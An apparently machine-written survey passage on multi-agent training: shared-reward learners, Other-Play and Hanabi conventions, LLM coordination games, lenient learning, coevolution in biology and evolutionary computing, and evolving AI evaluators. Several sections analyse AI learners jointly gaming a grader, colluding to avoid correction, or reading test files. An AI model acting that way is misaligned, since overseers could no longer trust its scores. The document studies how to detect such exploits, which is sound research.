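The cycling doesn't carry over to learners that share a reward. If both learners in the two-number game try to raise *ab*, the updates become *a* + *hb* and *b* + *ha*, and for small steps the score rises every time. The learners no longer undo each other's progress, so there is no rotation for a gradient penalty to damp. A pair that shares a reward can train smoothly into a joint exploit, so a steady learning curve is no evidence that the pair hasn't found one.

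Separate learning rates could still change which fixed point the pair reaches, as the order of turns did in the strict and lenient example, but they don't favor the honest one. Unrolled updates could do harm, since a learner that anticipates its partner's response may find exploits it would otherwise miss.

Replaying a past partner's outputs is useful in both settings, but in a GAN those outputs have correct labels, because an old generated image is certainly a fake. A coding agent's old attempts, however, were scored by the same grader that the pair may be exploiting, so replaying them can reinforce the exploit, as it could in *HarnessX*.

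The lesson about batches also applies well to proposers and solvers. A proposer that sets only long multiplication, or a solver that answers "0" to every question, may earn full reward on each item, and the problem becomes obvious only when someone compares many items. Variety alone isn't enough, because a set of checks can be varied and still useless, as in Sci-CoE.

The music study suggests that a pair with a shared reward could also benefit from an opposed learner trained on human work. That learner should catch exploits that make the output look unlike human work. It would probably miss a coding agent that reads the test files and then submits ordinary-looking code, and it could penalise a good solution just because people don't usually write it that way.

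## Teams that develop private conventions

The members of a team receive the same reward, unlike the two networks in a GAN, so they improve by adapting to one another, often in ways that outsiders can't follow. Researchers have studied this mainly in games, where the task is usually just to score well. This makes it easier to distinguish a team's private conventions from exploitation of a faulty grader.

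### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game for two players who can't communicate. Each picks one of ten levers. If they pick the same lever, they earn 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth; otherwise they earn nothing.

Two players who train together soon agree on one of the nine levers and earn 1.0 every time. Players in another training run will probably agree on a different one. When players from different runs are paired, they match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that differs from all the rest, so two strangers can both single it out and earn 0.9 every time. Players trained only to maximise their training score would never choose it, because it lowers their reward by 0.1 with a familiar partner, even though it raises their reward by 0.79 with an unfamiliar one.

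Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, uses the fact that the nine levers are interchangeable, so relabelling them leaves the game unchanged. It trains the team to maximise

average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

where J is the expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the players' policies. If both players choose the 0.9 lever with probability *p*, this average is 0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9. It equals 0.9 when *p* is 1 but only 0.11 when *p* is 0, because the relabelling breaks any agreement about the nine levers. (The second outcome is still a fixed point, since a player gains nothing by switching to the tenth lever alone.) Across 30 training runs, the Other-Play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and also coordinated on it with agents from other runs.

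Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with a different training method. They assume that the designers know the game's symmetries and that the levers have no labels that both players could use.

### Hanabi in self-play and cross-play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with five colours and ranks from 1 to 5. The team builds a stack of each colour in rank order and scores one point per card, up to 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. A hint points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank, and hints are limited. Three misplayed cards end the game.

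A team can give a hint a meaning that isn't in the rules. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. To prevent such codes, Other-Play randomly relabels the colours for each player separately in every training game. One player's "blue" may then appear to the other as "red", so a code that depends on blue fails during training.

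Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, a leading Hanabi method at the time. They also tested an auxiliary task in which agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable, discardable or unknown. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds, and paired every agent with every other agent from the same method. In the resulting *cross-play matrix*, rows give the first player and columns the second. The diagonal contains self-play scores, from agents playing with their training partners, and the other cells contain cross-play scores.

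| Training method | Average self-play score | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, so they did not show which agents would play well with partners they had not trained with. Other-Play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points while barely lowering the self-play score. The auxiliary task alone raised the cross-play score slightly more, though it does not involve symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards.

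Relabelling the colours can't break a code that treats all colours alike. For example, one Other-Play agent that played poorly with others used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Cross-play scores also fell as the networks became more complex and found more varied strategies.

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so cross-play between similar agents can greatly overstate how well an agent will play with people. To make human tests cheaper, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides stand-ins for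 human partners, trained on more than 100,000 human games.

### Later tests of what agents have learned together

Most cross-play studies train one program with several random seeds, although independent developers would write their own programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this difference matters for Other-Play. They trained 22 versions that differed in details such as the network type and learning-rate schedule, and discarded 11 that played badly even with their own training partners. The remaining agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The test covered one game, Yokai, and all the versions used the same base learning algorithm.

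Off-belief learning, introduced in 2021, is meant to control conventions without requiring a list of a game's symmetries. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes it as training an agent to interpret past actions as if a fixed policy had chosen them. At the first level, that policy acts at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. At each later level, the agent assumes a partner from the level before, which lets agents build conventions in steps that other developers can reproduce.

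In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured conventions in Hanabi more directly than a partner swap does, since a fall in score after a swap doesn't show what the convention was. For each card played, they used the hints and visible cards to calculate the exact probability that it would be a mistake. The gap between this prediction and the actual failure rate shows how much better the players did than the literal information predicts. The gap rose from 1.6 percentage points for level-1 agents to 21.7 for level-5 agents, and was 26.2 for people on an online platform whose community teaches conventions. Partners who choose to hint playable cards can also produce a gap, so it doesn't measure codes alone.

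Fukushima and Puphal also stopped agents from making certain kinds of play and compared the drop in score with the drop from blocking equally frequent plays at random. Blocking one high-gap kind lowered the score only slightly, partly because the agents conveyed the same meaning in other situations. Blocking several together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking each separately added up to only 0.77. Blocking suspicious kinds of play one at a time can therefore make a team look less dependent on conventions than it is.

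Varied training helps agents handle the kinds of change it includes. In a foraging game in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained in many environments handled new goal locations well but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the locations and partners were new, these agents performed about half as well as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

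### Language models as partners

Language models can bring conventions to a game without having trained on it together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and her partner, Bob, has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If they share a code, signaling with the light earns 10 points. If Bob doesn't know what the light means and guesses, it earns 0 on average, so strangers do better to remove the wall and earn 5.

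Pairs of different frontier models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean cat, so it coordinated well with itself, but in one failed game GPT-5.2 treated dog as the natural meaning. Coordination got worse when Hayler and colleagues told the models that they were playing with an identical copy. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials without this information but in only about 5% with it, even though its copies shared no consistent code.

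Greater ability didn't reliably help. The small model Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Shared language can also help agents that haven't trained together coordinate. In another game, models that wrote their strategies as programs independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, and earned nearly the maximum score in cross-play. Methods that ignore labels must choose a safer, lower-scoring option there. But alphabetical order is an unreliable basis for agreement, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English while "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

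Hayler and colleagues then added a principle to every model's prompt, telling it to avoid arbitrary conventions. All the models began removing the wall. The principle reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made the models too cautious in games where partners could have established a convention during play.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* that the best of 17 models averaged about 15 to 18 points in full Hanabi. Teams that mixed Grok-3-mini with o4-mini scored between the two models' self-play averages of 14.9 and 11.3, with no sign of the collapse seen in SAD agents. This may be because the models learned from much the same human writing, but Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pairing. The models also play less well than SAD agents, so they may rely on fewer private conventions.

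### Actions that suit many partners

Learners can also settle for a mediocre result because doing one's part of the best joint action goes badly unless the other learner does the same. Claus and Boutilier showed this with the climbing game, in which the players' two actions pick a cell in a table and both players receive the amount in it.

| | Column player: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
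| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a partner who chooses at random, the row player averages −6.33 with A, −5.67 with B and 1.67 with C. The column player also does best with C. Both therefore move toward C early in training, when they explore a lot, and earn 5. This is called *relative overgeneralisation*: a learner prefers an action that works tolerably with many partners to one that works very well with the right partner.

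Claus and Boutilier's learners improved slightly on that outcome but still missed the payoff of 11. With the column player on C, the row player found that B paid 6. The column player then found that switching to B raised the payoff to 7, and the pair stayed there. Neither will switch to A alone, because that pays −30. If a partner chooses only between A and B, A is the better reply only when the partner chooses A more than 47% of the time.

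The caution that helps strangers in the lever game therefore hurts partners who could have learned to coordinate. The problem also gets worse with more players. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a version in which *n* players earn *n* if they all choose the best action, nothing if only some do, and *n*/2 if none do. When the others choose at random among three actions, a safe action earns 2^(*n* − 2) times as much on average as the best one. It earns the same amount with two players and 16 times as much with six.

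### Lenient learning

A *lenient* learner ignores many low rewards early in training because its partner may have caused them. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) gave each action a "temperature" that fell slightly each time a learner chose it. While the temperature was high, the learner usually ignored rewards below its current estimate for that action. As the temperature fell, it ignored them less often.

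Over 7,500 moves, lenient players reached 11 in about 99.2% of runs of the climbing game and settled on 7 in the rest. Panait and colleagues also tried a version in which choosing B together gave a reward of either 14 or 0 at random. A player that remembered only its best reward would prefer B, although B's reward averages 7. Lenient players still chose A in 99.9% of runs, because repeated zeros eventually lowered their estimate for B. When every reward was random, they succeeded in about 93.5% of runs, compared with around 40% for an earlier method called FMQ.

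Larger games are harder. In *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) turned the climbing game into a firefighting task with movement and limited vision. Lenient learners mostly did well when they could see each other make the crucial choice, but settled on worse outcomes when they couldn't. Lucky rewards misled learners that stayed lenient, while penalties for miscoordination drove those that became strict away from the best action. The paper's method discards whole episodes whose rewards fall outside the range typical of coordinated play, and it consistently found the best outcome.

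The idea also works with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed the updates that make actions less likely when they do worse than expected. Their method found the best joint actions in small matrix games, beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 larger tasks and matched them on the other six. They left games with random rewards to later work.

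Like Claus and Boutilier's optimistic exploration, lenience would do harm in the strict and lenient scaffold example, where the exploit scores highest.

### Rewarding each agent's contribution

A team reward also doesn't show who earned it. In a large team, a good action can receive a low reward because someone else made a mistake, and an idle member can receive a high one. *Credit assignment* methods try to separate these contributions. One approach rewards agent *i* for its marginal contribution:

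D_i = G(*a*) − G(*a* with agent *i*'s action replaced by a default)

where G is the team reward and *a* is everyone's actions. COMA, a method from 2018, uses a related calculation. It learns to predict the team's future reward, then compares the action an agent took with the average over the actions it could have taken, keeping the other agents' actions fixed.

Rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution can remove much of the noise caused by teammates, but it doesn't solve the climbing game. Suppose the column player chooses B and the row player's default is C, which would pay 0. Subtracting that 0 leaves the row player with −30 for A and 7 for B, so B still looks better. The subtracted amount depends only on what the others do, so it can't change which of an agent's actions ranks highest.

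Results with larger systems are consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods became widely successful on team benchmarks only when simpler successors to COMA applied a standard single-agent algorithm to each team member. These newer methods could still settle on a poor joint action. In *CURO*, Shi and Liu (2022) also found relative overgeneralisation in methods that learn action values and methods that adjust policies directly. They overcame severe cases by first training on versions of the task with altered rewards.

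Rewarding each learner for its marginal contribution can also reinforce both halves of a joint exploit. In the scaffold example, the lenient scaffold adds 0.55 to the score when the model takes the shortcut, and the shortcut adds 0.30 when the scaffold is lenient. Each learner gets credit for its part because removing either part would lower the score.

### Languages that only the team understands

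When agents communicate in words, training them on a shared reward can change what the words mean, which researchers call *language drift*. A model trained on human conversations starts out using words in their ordinary sense, but later training for reward preserves those meanings only as far as they help the agents earn reward.

Lewis and colleagues, in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), trained two agents to divide a set of books, hats and balls. The agents valued the items differently, and each was rewarded according to the value it placed on the items it received, so their interests partly conflicted. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiations, then practised bargaining through reinforcement learning. When both agents kept learning at this stage, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept one agent fixed after it had learned to imitate people and trained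 only the other.

A frozen partner keeps the pair's language from drifting because it responds usefully only to messages it already understands. But its weaknesses are also fixed, and the learner can exploit them as a writer exploits a frozen judge. For example, the learner may find an odd phrase that makes this partner concede. Freezing also limits what the pair can learn, since one side never improves.

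Agents that start without a human language have even less incentive to develop one that people can read. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur and colleagues studied a game in which one agent saw an object with a shape, colour and style, and the other asked questions to identify two of the properties. Each property had four values, giving 64 objects. With a large vocabulary, the answering agent could give every object its own symbol and ignore the question. The pair did very well on objects from training but poorly on new combinations, because they had no symbols for them.

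Kottur and colleagues made the agents' language more systematic by restricting the vocabulary and removing the answering agent's memory of earlier exchanges. That agent then had to use separate symbols for properties such as colour and shape, and the pair did much better on new objects. The shared reward alone did not favour this language over the list of codes, because both gave correct answers in training.

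### What cross-play can and can't distinguish

SAD agents that score 24 points in Hanabi with their training partners have correctly played 24 cards, so their conventions raise real performance. They are over-specialised, like the policies that depend on the wording of their skill library, but they don't exploit a faulty score.

Suppose instead that a bug in a Hanabi program awarded an extra point whenever two players gave the same hint in succession. If the players in every training run learned to exploit the bug, cross-play scores would stay high, and only a count of the cards played correctly would reveal the problem.

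| | Score falls in cross-play | Score stays high in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Score reflects good work** | SAD agents in Hanabi | SAD agents with Other-Play and the auxiliary task |
| **Score reflects an exploit** | A pair with its own code for fooling the grader | Any pair using a bug that every run finds |

Cross-play distinguishes between the columns but not between the rows. It can also miss poor performance that involves no exploit. If every pair in the climbing game settles on B, agents from different runs will coordinate perfectly and earn 7, and the cross-play scores won't show that they could have earned 11.

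## Coevolution in biology and evolutionary computing

Cross-play replaces a learner's partner with one from another training run, and biologists use a similar test in which the partner comes from another time. They study species that adapt to each other, such as a host and its parasite. Pairing one species with the other's past or future form can show whether the two have improved or only repeated the same adaptations. Researchers in evolutionary computing, who use mutation and selection to design programs, faced the same question in the 1990s.

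### Parasites from the past and future

Two species coevolve when each affects which variants of the other survive, which biologists call *reciprocal selection*. Suppose a pond contains two types of water flea, and each type of parasite can infect only one of them. While the first flea is common, the parasites that infect it spread and make it rarer. The second flea then becomes common, and its parasites spread in turn. Rare types always have the advantage, so each type alternates between common and rare without becoming better overall. Biologists call this pattern *Red Queen dynamics*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place.

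Coevolution can also produce lasting improvement, known as an *arms race*. Hosts then keep their resistance to old parasites as they gain resistance to new ones, and parasites become able to infect more kinds of host.

Infection rates between hosts and parasites from the same date don't distinguish the two patterns. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* points out that these rates may hardly change in either case, because each side's adaptations offset the other's. A *time-shift experiment* tests one side from a single date against the other side's past, present and future. "Future" means later than that date, so the experimenter needs stored samples that can be revived. The table shows the two patterns with invented infection rates.

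| Parasites from | Arms race | Red Queen dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| The past | 20% | 40% |
| The same time as the hosts | 50% | 70% |
| The future | 80% | 40% |

Buckling and Rainey (2002) found the first pattern. They grew bacteria in the laboratory with a virus that infects them and froze samples of both along the way, so that bacteria could be tested against viruses from earlier and later in the experiment. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that in this kind of test, the bacteria resisted ancestral viruses best and viruses from 15 bacterial generations ahead worst. Buckling and Rainey also found that the bacteria came to resist a wider range of viruses, and the viruses to infect a wider range of bacteria, so neither side was just replacing one narrow adaptation with another.

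Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) found the second pattern in nature. Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* leave resting eggs in pond sediment, and a bacterium that infects the fleas leaves spores there. *Back to the future in a petri dish* explains how researchers hatch eggs from different layers of the sediment, each from a different time. Decaestecker and colleagues exposed fleas from each layer to parasites from that layer and from the layers before and after it. Parasites from the same layer infected the most fleas, but over the whole period the parasites did steadily more damage to the fleas they infected. A pair of species can therefore cycle in one trait while another trait changes in a lasting direction.

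The test's result can depend on the dates chosen. If the types in the invented pond take ten years to complete a cycle, parasites from ten years ahead will be as good at infecting today's fleas as today's parasites are. A test covering only the first few years of a type's rise could produce results that look like an arms race. The pattern can also depend on population size. In *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution*, large populations showed the Red Queen pattern in host fertility, but small ones didn't.

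The same design works for learning systems. In *MedicalRSI*, Wang and colleagues paired scaffolds and Solvers from different rounds, and the later versions of each did better. But nature has no grader whose score is meant to measure something else, so a parasite that cycles forever isn't failing at a task, and one that finds a new way into its host isn't cheating. A time-shift test can therefore distinguish improvement from cycling but, like cross-play, it can't distinguish good work from an exploit.

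### Three ways that artificial coevolution fails

In the early 1990s, Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. According to Cartlidge's *Rules of Engagement* (2004), ordinary evolution gave poor results, so Hillis also evolved the test lists, selecting those that the networks failed to sort. The best network this produced used only one more comparison than the best then known. By analogy with biology, researchers call the networks hosts and the lists parasites.

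The lists replaced a fixed grader with one that became harder as the networks improved. But each side's score now depended on its current opponents, and three failures became common. In *cycling*, populations return to strategies they had abandoned, which can also happen in GANs. In *disengagement*, one side wins every contest, so all the winners get the same score, as do all the losers. Selection then has no differences in score to act on, and both populations drift at random. In a *mediocre stable state*, both sides perform poorly but neither gains by improving, sometimes because each side's behaviour rewards the other for not changing.

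### A game where every winner is worse

To study these failures, Watson and Pollack invented games simple enough that anyone can calculate how good a player really is (*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, 2001). In one game, a player is a list of numbers, and higher numbers are better. A contest compares two players only at the position in the list where their numbers are closest, and the player with the higher number there wins.

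Funes and Pujals give an example in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution* in which each player has two numbers. Adding 1 to each number in their example gives the players (3, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 1).

| Champion | Challenger | Differences | Deciding number | Winner | Winner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (0, 3) | 3 and 1 | Second | (0, 3) | 3 |
| (0, 3) | (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | First | (1, 1) | 2 |
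| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 2 and 1 | Second | (3, 2) | 5 |

The first champion's total is 5. The next two champions each beat the one before, but their totals are 3 and 2. A third successful challenge returns the pair to where it started. Someone who saw only the contest results would count three improvements.

Noble's *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes how populations behaved in such games. When each player had a single number and faced 15 opponents, two populations of 25 drove each other's numbers to the maximum. When each player faced only one opponent, the populations repeatedly disengaged. When players had ten numbers and the number on which two players differed most decided each contest, the populations specialised in a few numbers at a time and never produced a player that was good across all ten. When the number on which they differed least decided it, selection could lower the players'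 real quality.

The most-similar rule doesn't always prevent progress. Funes and Pujals analysed a hill-climber that makes a small random change to a player with two unbounded numbers and keeps the change if the new player beats the old one. Half of the winning changes raise both numbers, while the other half raise one but lower the other by more, which reduces the total. The gains are larger on average than the losses, so the climber moves steadily upward. They prove that it wanders aimlessly only in games where the winning changes cancel out exactly. If the numbers have an upper limit, though, the climber approaches the best player without reliably reaching it.

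Their result may differ from Watson and Pollack's because the original experiments used ten bounded numbers. Either way, the existence of circular victories doesn't show that a particular system is cycling, so researchers have to measure its progress to find out.

### Backgammon and the student who placates the teacher

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) trained a backgammon player with a similar hill-climber. The player was a neural network with 3,980 weights, all initially zero. Each generation, the program added noise to the champion's weights and played the resulting mutant against the champion.

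At first, a mutant that won more than half its games replaced the champion. The networks improved quickly and then "sank into mediocrity", because a lucky novice could replace a good champion. Pollack and Blair therefore played the games in pairs, with the same dice and the order of play reversed, and moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way toward a winning mutant's. As training went on, they also raised the number of wins a mutant needed.

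After 100,000 generations, the network won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a fixed program of moderate strength that had learned from human experts' preferences. Results against PUBEVAL had begun to falter from about generation 20,000, but this decline was not visible in the contests between mutants and champions, which mutants were winning more often than before.

In a second check, similar to a time-shift experiment, Pollack and Blair saved the champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 and tested players from throughout the run against them. The win rate against each champion rose almost steadily and passed 50% around the generation that champion came from. Later players had therefore kept most of the earlier players' abilities, as in an arms race.

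Coevolution also worked better than training against a fixed opponent. When Pollack and Blair used one of the three saved networks as the opponent throughout training, the learner did worse against PUBEVAL than a learner whose opponent improved with it. The learner soon had little left to learn from a weak opponent, and a strong one was too hard to beat at the start.

Pollack and Blair describe self-play as a game between a teacher and a student to explain why it usually fails. The teacher tries to expose the student's weaknesses, while the student tries to avoid correction. The teacher may ask easy questions if their rewards are too similar, or questions that are too hard if their rewards are opposed. In backgammon, the mutant acts as teacher and the champion as student.

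The two networks can settle into a mediocre stable state by "throwing" alternate games. For example, if both play badly whenever they move first, each wins one game of every pair and the champion's weights stay the same. This arrangement seems fragile, because a mutant that played both games properly would usually win the pair. In a game such as chess, aiming for draws is a safer way to avoid correction, because even a mutant that plays properly cannot beat a champion that forces a draw. Pollack and Blair see the same problem in schools, when students get every answer right and give the teacher good evaluations in return for not asking harder questions.

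Pollack and Blair suggest that backgammon resists such collusion. It has no draws, and the dice keep forcing players into new positions. While the two sides' pieces can still block each other, the chance of winning usually stays between about 15% and 85%, so a few bad moves rarely lose the game. These measurements fit the explanation, but they didn't test the same hill-climber on a game without these features.

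Ficici and Pollack (1998) designed a game in which they could control the balance between cooperation and competition. A generator produces a string of zeros and ones, and two predictors guess the next digit. The generator earns reward when the "friendly" predictor guesses correctly and the "hostile" one doesn't. If the generator played with only the friendly predictor, it could repeat a single digit forever and both would score perfectly. With only the hostile predictor, the generator could become too complex for it and leave it with nothing to learn from. Using both discourages these outcomes. It also lets an observer measure the complexity of the strings without relying on the players' scores.

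### Archives of past opponents

In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), Rosin and Belew proposed a "hall of fame" that stores the best player from each generation. New players face a sample from this archive as well as current opponents, so selection favors those that keep old skills. Rosin and Belew tested this and two related methods on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

In the number game, an archive stops the second false step. Suppose (0, 3) has replaced (3, 2), and a new champion must beat both. The player (1, 1) beats (0, 3) but loses to (3, 2), so the system rejects it. The player (4, 4) beats both and can take over. The archive couldn't prevent the first false step because it then contained only (3, 2).

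Funes and Pujals studied a strict form of this rule, in which a mutant must beat each of a fixed number of its most recent predecessors. A hill-climber using this rule still wandered aimlessly in the games where the simple hill-climber did. An archive also contains only opponents that the system has already produced. In some experiments, players trained with a hall of fame beat their own ancestors more reliably but lost to players trained without one. Steady progress against past partners is therefore weaker evidence of general skill than it seems.

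### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

An archive may not help with disengagement, because a parasite that beats every current host may easily beat the old ones too. In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) instead give the highest reward to parasites that win somewhat less often than the most successful parasite. They took the idea from biology, where a parasite that kills its host too quickly may not get the chance to spread.

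Let *x* be a parasite's number of wins divided by the highest number in its population, and let λ be the virulence, between 0.5 and 1. The parasite's fitness, which determines its chance of reproducing, is

*f*(*x*, λ) = 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ²

This is highest at *x* = λ, where it equals 1.

| Wins relative to the best parasite | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
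| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

A host that sometimes beats a parasite scores better than one that never does, so selection among the hosts can continue. Rewarding task setters for a moderate solve rate follows the same reasoning. But the formula can't restart the contest once every parasite beats every host, because *x* is then 1 for all the parasites and they all get the same fitness again.

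Cartlidge and Bullock tested the method with strings of 100 zeros and ones, where the string with more ones wins. Mutation favoured the parasites, because their mutated digits became ones 75% of the time, compared with 50% for hosts. In a typical run with λ = 1, the populations disengaged twice, the second time from generation 250 to 500, and both lost much of their progress. When the researchers repeated the run but lowered λ to 0.75 at generation 250, the second disengagement didn't happen. With λ = 0.75 throughout, the populations stayed engaged and reached a consistently high level.

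A second game compared this method with *resource sharing*, which encourages variety by giving players more credit for beating opponents that few others can beat. The hosts had to match parasites that could challenge them in two ways. Without either method, the populations cycled. Resource sharing kept the hosts varied, but they split into two groups of specialists and the system settled into a mediocre stable state. With λ = 0.5, the hosts became generalists that could cope with both challenges.

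However, moderate parasites don't push hosts all the way to the best solution, and in 2003 Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way to adjust λ during a run. They published a fuller study in 2004. In a thesis from the same year, Cartlidge reported that reduced virulence also helped with sorting networks and outperformed the only known competing methods. The thesis also includes trials in which λ changed automatically.

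### Measuring against a fixed outside set

Archives and reduced virulence change the contest, but neither establishes how good the players are. In backgammon, games against PUBEVAL provided a measure of skill and helped settle a dispute about how Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing players compared with the networks Gerald Tesauro had trained by reinforcement learning in 1992. Pollack and Blair's best players won about 45% of games against PUBEVAL, and they believed this was roughly the level of Tesauro's networks, which had never been tested against it. When Tesauro ran that test for *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (Tesauro, 1998), he found that the hill-climbing players were substantially weaker.

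Learners can outgrow a fixed test. Once every candidate passes, the test no longer shows which is best. In a blog post about their own system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that long searches with a fixed evaluator stalled for this reason. Their system therefore lets the evaluator improve while holding it to a fixed outside set.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a system that improves AI agents by editing their code, without training the underlying language models. The system keeps an archive of code folders, each containing task agents, evaluators that grade their work, and a meta-agent that edits the folder to make new versions. In one experiment, the task agents write scientific papers and the evaluators review them.

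The system divides the search into epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces challengers to that evaluator. At the end of the epoch, the system tests the evaluator and its challengers on an anchor, such as human decisions to accept or reject papers, and the best one grades the agents in the next epoch.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate so that a challenger doesn't win by luck. After *S* successes and *F* failures, the estimate is a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*), which describes the plausible success rates. At the 5th percentile, five successes in five attempts give an estimate of 0.61, while 90 in 100 give about 0.84. Pollack and Blair also raised the number of wins a mutant needed, to guard against luck. If every candidate's estimate is within η of its true score on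 the anchor, the new evaluator's true score is at most 2η below the old one's.

When the system replaces an evaluator, it deletes all scores that depended on the old one. Otherwise, an agent that scored well under a lenient evaluator would keep its high rank under a strict one. The system keeps unit test results, which don't depend on the evaluator. In a control run that kept the old scores, the correlation between the rankings before and after a replacement stayed at 0.90 or higher. With deletion, the rankings changed much more. This shows that deletion lets the new evaluator influence the search, but not that the new ranking is better.

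Regrading old work takes computation, so the system replaces evaluators less often as the search goes on. If the total number of evaluations doubles with each epoch, a search of *B* evaluations needs at most about 2*B* regradings. Regrading everything after each evaluation would require a number of regradings proportional to *B*².

The comparison system, HGM-H, uses the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator. The table gives the best agent that each search found.

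| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks | Held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, programming exercises | Held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing scientific papers | Accepted by AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing olympiad proofs | Mean grade out of 7 from AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are the strongest evidence of better work, because they come from the benchmarks' own tests on tasks that neither search had used. In these experiments, the agents' scores during the search also came partly from tests, and the evolving code reviewer only added a second assessment. However, each method's search was run only once per benchmark, so some of the difference may be luck.

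The proof results are less clear. One of the three graders was the evaluator that had evolved with the prover. Without that evaluator's grades, the coevolved prover's mean grade was 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the prover from the fixed-evaluator search and 4.08 for one that people had designed by hand. The standard errors are around 0.4 for the full panel, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

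The paper panel also included a reviewer from the new system. Without that reviewer, the average acceptance rates are still 43.7% and 25.7%, so the writer hadn't merely learned to please its own reviewer. But all the reviewers were AI systems. The anchor tests whether a reviewer agrees with people about papers in an existing dataset, not about papers by the system's own writer, which is where a weakness shared by several AI reviewers would matter.

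Iacob and colleagues found one such weakness in the fixed-evaluator search, whose reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. To counter it, they collected the AI papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them, while still scoring those reviewers on the human decisions. The collection works like an archive of past opponents, except that it assumes every stored paper deserved rejection, so a reviewer could earn the reward by recognising AI prose instead of bad science.

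The resulting reviewer accepted 29–31% of the new system's papers and 32% of those in the human dataset. Equal rates are fair only if the two sets are equally good, which nobody measured. People had accepted half of the papers in the human dataset, and the reviewer agreed with their decisions about 80% of the time. Together, these figures imply that the reviewer rejected nearly 40% of the papers people had accepted and accepted about 2% of those they had rejected.
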